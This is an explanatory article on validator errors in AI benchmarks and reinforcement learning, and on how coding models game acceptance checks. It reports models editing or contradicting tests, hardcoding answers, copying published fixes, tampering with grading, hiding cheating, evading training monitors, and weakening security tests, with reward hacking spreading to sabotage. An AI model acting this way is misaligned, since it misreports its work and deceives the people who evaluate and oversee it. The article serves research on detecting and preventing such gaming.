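A developer with an automatic validator can let a model keep trying until an artifact passes. Suppose 20% of attempts are correct, every correct attempt passes, and so do 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are correct passes and 8 are wrong passes, so 20/28, or 71.4%, of accepted artifacts are correct. More attempts make a pass more likely but do not change this share, because each new attempt has the same chances as the one before. Iyengar proves a formula for the probability that N attempts yield a correct accepted artifact, when the system picks at random among those that pass. In the notation used here, it is

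S_N = (tq / a) · (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of passes that are correct, and the second is the probability that anything passes.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | Something passes | The accepted artifact is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 80.7% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 96.3% | 68.8% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 71.3% |

The last column counts a case as a failure when no attempt passes, so it approaches 71.4% but never exceeds it. A developer who sees only the passes would think 20 attempts had almost solved the problem.

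Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit for language models that write short programs. They drew at least 200 attempts per task from HumanEval and at least 50 per task from MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the enlarged tests to judge which of those were correct. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate even with unlimited attempts, because the share of their passing programs that were correct was below that rate.

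This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that tests accept a smaller share of weak models' wrong programs, because weak models write many more wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5%, about 12% of its passes are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and has an f of 31%, about 5% of its passes are wrong.

The constant 71.4% applies to a single task, or to tasks of equal difficulty. When difficulty varies, extra attempts lower the share of passing programs that are correct. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues treat 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs, so 96% of passes are correct on easy tasks but only 37% on hard ones. Most easy tasks pass at the first attempt, so later passes come mainly from hard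 tasks. The overall share of passes that are correct therefore falls from 84% with one attempt per task to 72% with unlimited attempts.

Whether to keep trying therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4. In the same example, one attempt per task gains 0.12 on average, while unlimited attempts lose 0.42. In the researchers' experiments with these values, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. They did not include computing costs, which would lower the limit further. Those models are old, and a stronger model or better tests would change the numbers.

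False rejects do less harm in repeated sampling, because a model can usually produce another correct attempt, but they matter more when attempts are few. In Iyengar's study of software patches filtered by a language model, filtering reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was one attempt per issue, because the filter rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. The best policy was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

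Adding more verdicts helps only if they catch different mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the final success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change raised that rate by up to 4.8 points. Tests can also share a mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models wrote tests that followed a false premise in the request, and adding more of these tests did little to improve the choice among 64 candidate programs.

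### When a pass is the reward

Reinforcement learning uses the validator's verdicts to update the model. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the validator accepts one of them and one wrong attempt. If accepted attempts earn 1 and rejected attempts earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Both accepted attempts are above the average, so training makes the wrong one more likely along with the correct one. The rejected correct attempt is below the average, so training discourages it as much as the five rejected wrong attempts.

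On average, a correct attempt earns t and a wrong one f, so the difference t − f, which compresses benchmark scores, also determines whether training improves the model. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model of GRPO to show that random errors merely slow learning when t − f is positive, stop it when t − f is zero, and make the model worse when t − f is negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt.

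| Correct work accepted (t) | Wrong work accepted (f) | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results fit the predicted direction. They don't show that the noisier runs would eventually catch up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps.

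The two rows with a difference of 0.3 suggest that false accepts do more damage than false rejects. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes rare rewards count for more. At the start, when most attempts are wrong, a validator that accepts 70% of wrong work rewards most attempts. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, its signal is then less than half as strong as that of the validator that rejects 70% of correct work. The order reverses once most attempts are correct, but these runs never reached that point.

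*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of validator errors published up to September 2026 and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Models often tolerate a lot of random error. When Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though t − f was still 0.4, so the theory does not predict every case.

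Training can also raise scores even when the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which accept right and wrong answers equally often (t = f). Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. The test problems may have been in Qwen's original training data, since the model could complete the text of more than half of them from the first 60%, but researchers still disagree about the cause. The result weakens the evidence as a whole, because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

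### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the work is correct, so a model cannot learn to trigger one. Most real validators make systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the output. For example, a weak set of unit tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Training can make the feature that triggers these errors more common, which raises f.

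Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a validator for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the success rate reached 85.6% with a correct validator. It levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python".

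The words had different effects because they brought different habits with them. A model can write "Certainly!" and then work out the sum as usual. To use the word "python", the models began to write code and invent its output, and training rewarded this instead of arithmetic. A low initial error rate gave no protection, because training made the trigger more common. When the validator accepted answers that were close but wrong, f rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

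Systematic false rejects were mostly less harmful. When the validator rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct validator. Models can also adapt in unwanted ways, as when one switched to Chinese after the validator rejected correct answers in English.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied naturally occurring validator errors. Zhang trained a small code model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original three or so tests per task and once with about 100 extra tests instead. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data.

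About half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected were actually wrong. The model had made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and they did not become more common. Training seems to have rewarded these existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit weak tests. Two other small models gave similar results, but larger models or longer training might not.

### Which corrections have worked in training

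A counterpart of the Rogan–Gladen correction replaces each training reward r with (r − f)/(t − f), where t is the share of correct work that passes and f is the share of wrong work that passes. The new reward averages 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work. With t at 80% and f at 10%, a pass earns 1.29 and a failure earns −0.14. Chance variation grows as t approaches f, as it does for scores. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would undo the correction, so researchers apply it after that step.

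According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a version that needs only the rate of false rejects. They estimate that rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. When the validator rejected a particular format, the method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real validators, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

These corrections assume one error rate for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) broke that assumption by putting a model's own typical mistakes into the answer key. The correction then failed even when they supplied the true error rates, and only rechecking the key helped. Validator errors also tend to occur together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between a validator's errors on attempts at the same mathematics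 problem. At that level, eight attempts provide about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may arise because certain problems are harder.

Improving the validator used in training has brought modest gains. Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small model recheck only the answers a rule had rejected, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. They did not report how many wrong answers the small model let through. Replacing a standard rule-based checker with xVerify, a model that judges answers far more accurately, added only 0.8 points.

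Researchers have tested few remedies for false accepts that a model can trigger. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested such remedies during training, each limited to one task or a few models. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect validator at regular intervals. Training that had levelled off recovered when they used it every tenth step, though more slowly than normal. They had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

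## How do models game acceptance checks?

The leap-year function that left out the century rule passed its three tests because they were too weak to catch an honest mistake. A model that had read the tests could instead write a function that stores the right answers for the three tested years and returns False for all others. That function would also pass, but only because the model wrote it to fit the tests.

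Gaming a check, also called reward hacking, means causing a false accept by actively exploiting a weakness in the check. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, distinguishes this from ordinary false accepts, which arise passively from gaps in the tests. Test results alone can't distinguish the two, because the tests run the finished program and don't record how the model produced it.

This definition doesn't require the model to know that it is doing wrong. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models called the attempts wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what was allowed.

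If a model finds the developers' published fix and submits it, the patch probably works, and a user with that bug might be happy with it. The pass is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that the model can solve such problems itself. Benchmarks and training exist to measure or improve that ability, so researchers usually count copying as gaming.

### Four kinds of gaming

| Kind | In the leap-year task | What makes it possible |
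|---|---|---|
| Altering the tests | The model changes the expected answer for a year its function gets wrong | The model can edit the test file |
| Writing code for the known cases | The function stores the answers for the tested years | The tests are visible or easy to guess |
| Retrieving a published answer | The model copies a finished function from a later version of the project | Internet access, or files left on the machine |
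| Interfering with grading | The model changes how the validator records results | The tests run where the model can change things |

Opportunities to game acceptance checks are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without doing any of the tasks.

Models look for published answers when they can. In ProgramBench, models rebuild a program without its source code. When Yang and colleagues gave them internet access, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models. The instructions forbade cheating, but most of the flagged cases involved looking up the source code.

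In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui blocked the network and removed all later changes from each project's history so that there was no fix to find. Nearly every model tested still searched for one, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Such searches were rare on easy problems. Gui's count may be too high, because it includes listing the software libraries installed on the machine. An engineer might do that for ordinary reasons, and some of the tasks concerned missing libraries or header files.

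### Tests that contradict the request

To count gamed passes, researchers usually have to read what a model did and judge it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by changing the tests so that no correct program could pass them. They did so in two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one. A conflicting change keeps the right answer and adds a second test that contradicts it, as in this example:

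```python
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2024) == False
```

A function that does what the user asked fails in both versions, so the pass rate measures how often models game the checks. The ideal score is zero.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests for 103 hard contest-style problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept an altered test only if both the developers' fix and an empty patch failed it. They had no reference solutions for the contest problems, so they could not check those tests the same way.

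The models had instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the request. Each model could submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed.

With one-off changes, GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks but only 2.9% of the contest-style ones. This difference may be due mainly to the tools the model had, rather than the kind of task. It could edit files and run commands in the repository tasks, but it could only submit code in the contest-style ones, so it couldn't alter those tests.

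With conflicting changes, GPT-5 passed 54% of the repository tasks. This lower figure is probably better evidence of gaming, because passing two contradictory tests is much harder to explain as an honest mistake. When only one expected answer is wrong, a model may take the test as a correction to the request. In one task, the request was to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test still gave priority to an old name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and explained that it was preserving backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

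Models also differed in how they gamed the conflicting repository tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their gamed passes. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as recognising a particular test or giving different answers when asked the same question twice.

These rates describe what models do when no honest pass is possible. That situation is not typical, but it is not purely artificial. OpenAI's audit found tasks in the original SWE-bench Verified whose tests could reject a correct patch.

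### Instructions, test access and a way out

Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions, using conflicting tests:

| Change | Tasks and model | Gamed before | Gamed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest-style, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repository, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Several submissions, with feedback | Repository, average of all models | 33% | 38% |
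| Option to report a fault | Repository, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a fault | Repository, o3 | 49% | 12% |

All versions of the instructions prohibited editing the tests. The strictest version also told the model to stop if it found a faulty test and not to shape its code to pass. On the contest-style tasks, the strictest version nearly eliminated gaming by GPT-5, but o3 still gamed 33% of them. It had much less effect on repository tasks, where Claude Opus 4.1's gaming rate fell only from 55% to 50%. The wording did not significantly change scores on the original problems.

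Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed mainly by editing tests. However, a model that can read the tests can still tailor its code to the tested cases.

Feedback after each submission raised the pass rate on the solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, and gaming also increased. A model whose honest attempt fails may try something else if it gets another turn.

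With the option to report a fault, the model could end the run by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help. Without it, a model that had correctly identified the contradiction still had to use up its turns. Some of GPT-5's gaming therefore seems to have happened because it had no other way to finish. The option reduced gaming much less in Claude Opus 4.1. It did little harm on solvable tasks.

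### Have newer models stopped gaming?

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran the conflicting repository tasks on five newer Claude models. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 gamed 28% to 30% of them, and Fable 5 gamed 18%. These rates are well below the 50% for Opus 4.1, but the comparison is rough because the two teams set different limits on run length.

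The rate also depends on what an agent remembers. Before measuring it, Liang and colleagues gave each model ten jobs in which the program was correct and its test was out of date, so the right fix was to update the test. The models kept notes, which often contained a rule such as updating the test whenever it disagreed with the program. With these notes, the rate rose from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8, but by only four points for Sonnet 4.6 and one point for Fable 5. A low rate in a fresh session may therefore be a poor guide to the behavior of an agent that has worked on a project for months.

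Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when prompted not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on the model. The earlier Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% without that prompt and 37.5% with it.

On ordinary tasks, the figures vary enormously between models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classes some passes on SWE-bench Pro as violations:

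| Model | Passes examined | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |

The two companies' models attempted different numbers of tasks, so the figures are best compared within each company. Each company's later models had far fewer violations than its earlier ones. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Fable 5 had no violations in 295 passes. How often a model games acceptance checks evidently depends on the opportunities a benchmark offers as well as on the model.

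Frequent gaming can make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long they would take a person. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of these values reliable.

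### SpecBench: gaming or unfinished work?

On larger jobs, a developer may have little besides the tests to judge the code by, because nobody has time to read it all. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 such jobs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

Each job has two sets of tests. The visible ones, 59 on average, each cover a single feature. The hidden ones, 93 on average, combine features. For a database program, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The request calls for these combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference,

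gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed,

and call it the reward hacking gap.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. For Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the gap averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the method used to search for better versions. Weaker models had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size poorly predicts the gap for any single job (R² = 0.21).

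At least one large gap between visible and hidden test scores came from blatant gaming. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

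Most gaps had a different cause. In the database job, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate gaming, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified.

Combining features in one test lowers the pass rate even without gaming, just as all-pass rates fall when constraints are added. If five features each work 95% of the time and fail independently, a test that requires all five will pass 77% of the time, a gap of 18 points.

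Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision with a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. No one had tuned it to the visible tests, so the 14.5-point gap cannot come from gaming them.

Showing the agents tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. Apparently, some agents had failed only because they didn't know the features had to work together, while others couldn't make them work together even when shown the tests.

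The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not a good measure of gaming. Gaming can also leave no gap, since an agent that copied a complete compiler from the internet would pass both sets of tests.

### Catching gaming during training

For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team studied how its model Qwen-Turbo behaved on training tasks taken from GitHub. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet where a task did not need it. About 60% of all attempts passed. An automated review looked for shortcuts and compared their pass rates:

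| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the validator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

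Only the first two shortcuts were associated with a higher pass rate than average, and all the correlations were weak. The team concludes that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of the other shortcuts. This is plausible, but models may also use those shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, which they would usually fail anyway.

The team then added a monitor to the training. It searches the full record of each attempt, including commands, opened files and network use, for suspicious patterns such as opening the original pull request, and reduces the reward if it finds one. An AI reviewer periodically reads a sample of new attempts, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the list of patterns.

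The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. On average, gamed passes fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56% with the monitor, while clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the model trained with the monitor would have looked worse on the tests alone.

But the same monitor classified passes as gamed or clean, so any shortcuts it missed would count as clean. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught only 42% to 65% of the gamed passes on repository tasks when Zhong and colleagues used them as monitors. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to game in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but the true rate of gaming after training is probably above 0.56%.

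Models can also game language-model judges. When the Qwen Team used one to score web pages from their code and screenshots, the model being trained wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. This did not happen with a judge that assessed recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in.

### How many training tasks can a model exploit?

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference solution and counted a task as exploitable if the two gave different results on any input.

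Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Some differences may be harmless, and only 21.8% of tasks had a difference on an input that the issue mentions. The 49 tasks were the first in the dataset and came from two projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark. But the share of exploitable tasks depends on the model, so tests that are safe against one model may not be safe against its successor.

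When Rajan withheld the reference solution from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the model's passing "exploits" turned out to be the correct fix. An audit that checked only whether they passed, without comparing them with the reference solution, would have counted them as gaming.

Rajan examined successful attempts that other researchers had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, to see what the tests had rewarded. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference solution, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on a case described in the issue. A language model judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes, and estimates from further model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the share judged wrong was 5.4%. No person checked these judgements.

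Rajan doesn't divide the wrong fixes into gaming and honest mistakes. Some were clearly written just to pass the tests, including one that recognised the tests' random numbers and returned stored answers. Others could easily be mistakes, such as a program that loaded only 400 of 589 components.

### Does gaming lead to other misconduct?

A model that learns to game tests might learn only that, or it might become more willing to break rules in general. Rajan cites three studies that support the wider effect. In a well-known experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to game tests, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). Once the model had learned to game tests, it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research.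 The effect largely disappeared when the training instructions said that gaming was acceptable, which suggests that the damage came from breaking rules and not from the shortcuts themselves.

Zhong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), in which models were trained on simple tasks that rewarded gaming. In more complex tasks, these models sometimes changed the code that calculated their own reward and hid what they had done. Both experiments deliberately made gaming easy to learn, so they show that it can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

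Some evidence points the other way. In Zhang's study of weak tests, small models earned rewards for many wrong programs without learning to exploit the tests, so there was no gaming to spread. Claude Mythos Preview gamed more than a third of the impossible problems in *Reward Hacking*, but the paper reports no clear cases of it deceiving anyone for reasons unrelated to its task. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the paper doesn't compare the model with a version that never learned to game. Deception connected to gaming does occur. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating.

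Notes on legitimate test repairs can also lead agents to weaken correct tests, without any training or earlier gaming. Liang and colleagues gave new jobs to agents that had notes from the ten legitimate test repairs. In these jobs, the test was right and a safeguard was broken. In one, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The correct response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. In the 27 cases that involved security, three of the Claude models often changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. They did this in 77% to 80% of attempts with the notes, compared with at most 15% without them. They usually rewrote the test to expect the faulty result, so it would fail if somebody later repaired the safeguard.

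## How can a validator be tested and strengthened?

Researchers found most of the errors in SWE-bench and τ-bench only after others had published scores on them. A developer can find many such errors earlier by running the validator on artifacts whose correct verdict is known. The table shows this for the Zurich expense claim, whose five checks test whether the text parses, fits the schema, and has the right total, currency and dates.

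| Step | Submission | Correct verdict | Actual verdict | Error revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference solution | The claim as first printed | Pass | Pass | None (a failure would be a false reject) |
| 2. Empty answer | A claim with no items and a total of 0 | Fail | Pass | False accept |
| 3. Other correct answers | The same claim with dates written as 09.03.2026 | Pass | Fail | False reject |
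| 4. Plausible wrong answers | The hotel's name on the train ticket | Fail | Pass | False accept |

The empty claim passes because its total equals the sum of its items and it has no dates outside the trip. The developer can fix this by requiring at least one item in the schema. The agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing benefited from a similar gap.

The fifth step is to run real models and read the surprising passes and failures, which can reveal either error. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for agents that always fail an easy task, because the task may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on the hard tasks, because those tasks may contain a shortcut.

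If the reference solution fails, the tests, the solution or the machine may be at fault. Running the tests several times helps to find unstable ones. A pass is weaker evidence that the tests are sound than it seems, because developers often write them around the reference solution.

A pass can be faked. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) required the original developers' patches to pass in each of 397 test environments. The patches passed in 225 without repair, and a language model repaired 167 others. An audit then found that some repairs had rigged the result, for instance by giving the developers' patch special treatment. This was possible because the acceptance check ran inside the environment that the model was repairing. They discarded the 32 environments that the audit flagged and moved the grading to a separate container.

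For the third step, the best correct answers come from people or models who have not seen the reference solution. Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt each coding request from its description alone, and between them the models solved 78% of the requests in the final benchmark. Solving a request shows that its description contains enough information to pass the hidden tests, but an unsolved request may be either unfair or just difficult. Three models from different companies therefore compared every description with its tests. All three accepted about 75% of the descriptions on the first pass, and Cuadron and Gupta had models rewrite most of the rest. No person has reviewed the descriptions yet.

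### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues organized checks of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the validator returns a pass if and only if the task succeeded.

A score measures ability only if the benchmark has both task validity and outcome validity. A do-nothing agent passed τ-bench tasks without knowing any airline rules, so those tasks lack task validity. SWE-bench lacks outcome validity when its tests are too weak to reject a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

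Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting results. Some faults made scores too low. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. A validator that depends on live websites therefore needs to be retested after release or run on a frozen copy of the sites.

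The team also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One flaw was the check that searched a database log for the word SLEEP. The team found another by reading the passes for one type of attack, which agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs. The agent was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but it could reach the server directly without attacking the website. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points, about what they attribute to the SLEEP check alone.

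### Mutation testing

Developers can produce plausible wrong answers in bulk by making mutants, copies of a correct program that each contain one deliberate fault. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

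Here is a correct version of the leap-year function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The developer's original tests used the years 2024, 2023 and 2000. The table shows how these tests perform against five mutants, with and without one additional year.

| Change to the function | Original three tests | With 1900 added | With 1800 added |
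|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only `year % 4 == 0` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Remove `or year % 400 == 0` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Replace `or` with `and` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Replace `and` with `or` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Replace 400 with 200 | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Mutation score | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The developer can use the surviving mutants to decide which tests to add. A test for the year 1800 exposes both the missing century rule and the change from 400 to 200. The more obvious choice, 1900, exposes only the missing rule, because 1900 is not divisible by either number.

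If the developer replaces 400 with 16, no test can kill the mutant. Any year divisible by both 100 and 16 is also divisible by 400, so the function gives the same answers as before. Somebody has to recognise such equivalent mutants. The method also takes computing time. If a test suite takes one minute, running it on 74 mutants takes over an hour.

Mutation testing detects only false accepts. A suite that rejects every program would kill all the mutants, so the developer must also check that the tests pass on the correct program.

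### Why is line coverage a weaker guide?

Line coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and branch coverage measures whether they take both outcomes of each decision. Neither measures whether a test would notice a fault. Suppose the developer spreads the leap-year rule over several lines:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if year % 100 != 0:
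        return True
    return year % 400 == 0
```

Tests for the years 2023, 2024 and 2000 run every line and take every branch, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. But if someone changes the last line to `return True`, all three tests still pass. Coverage takes less compute to measure than a mutation score, though, because it needs only a single run of the tests.

ProgramBench, in which models rebuild a program without its source code, shows why a developer should also check the assertions. Yang and colleagues compared its model-written tests with the original developers' tests for 100 projects. The model-written tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, against 56.8% for the developers' tests, but many of the developers' tests were for single functions. On 12 projects that had tests of the whole program, the model-written tests ran slightly fewer lines, 62.2% against 66.1%.

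A test can run a lot of code and then check only that the program exited without an error. Yang and colleagues therefore used a tool that flags weak assertions, such as a search for a very short piece of text, and had the model revise them. On average, a dummy program that did none of the work passed 18.5% of a task's tests without the tool and 3.7% with it.

### How good are the tests that models write?

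*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) used mutants to measure how well agents can write tests from a specification. The researchers took 165 of ProgramBench's applications and wrote a detailed specification for each, typically about 5,600 words long. They also made an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement. The agents saw only the specification. Before scoring a suite, the researchers removed any test that failed on the correct program.

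| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants killed | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | $0.03 |

Two other models scored between Luna and Sol or about level with Sol. The agents understood the specifications well, since programs that Opus 5 and Astra wrote from the same texts passed about 92% of the reference tests. Giving agents the correct program to experiment with did not raise their mutation scores, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing what to test. Sol wrote only about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain. In one application, a command had to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored all but the first. Opus 5 detected the mutant by testing two paths, but Sol tested only one and missed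 it.

Egashira and colleagues made the mutants unusually narrow, and 73% of them fail exactly one test in the reference suite. Many real bugs cause several failures and are easier to catch, so a score of 55.5% doesn't mean that the tests would miss almost half of ordinary bugs.

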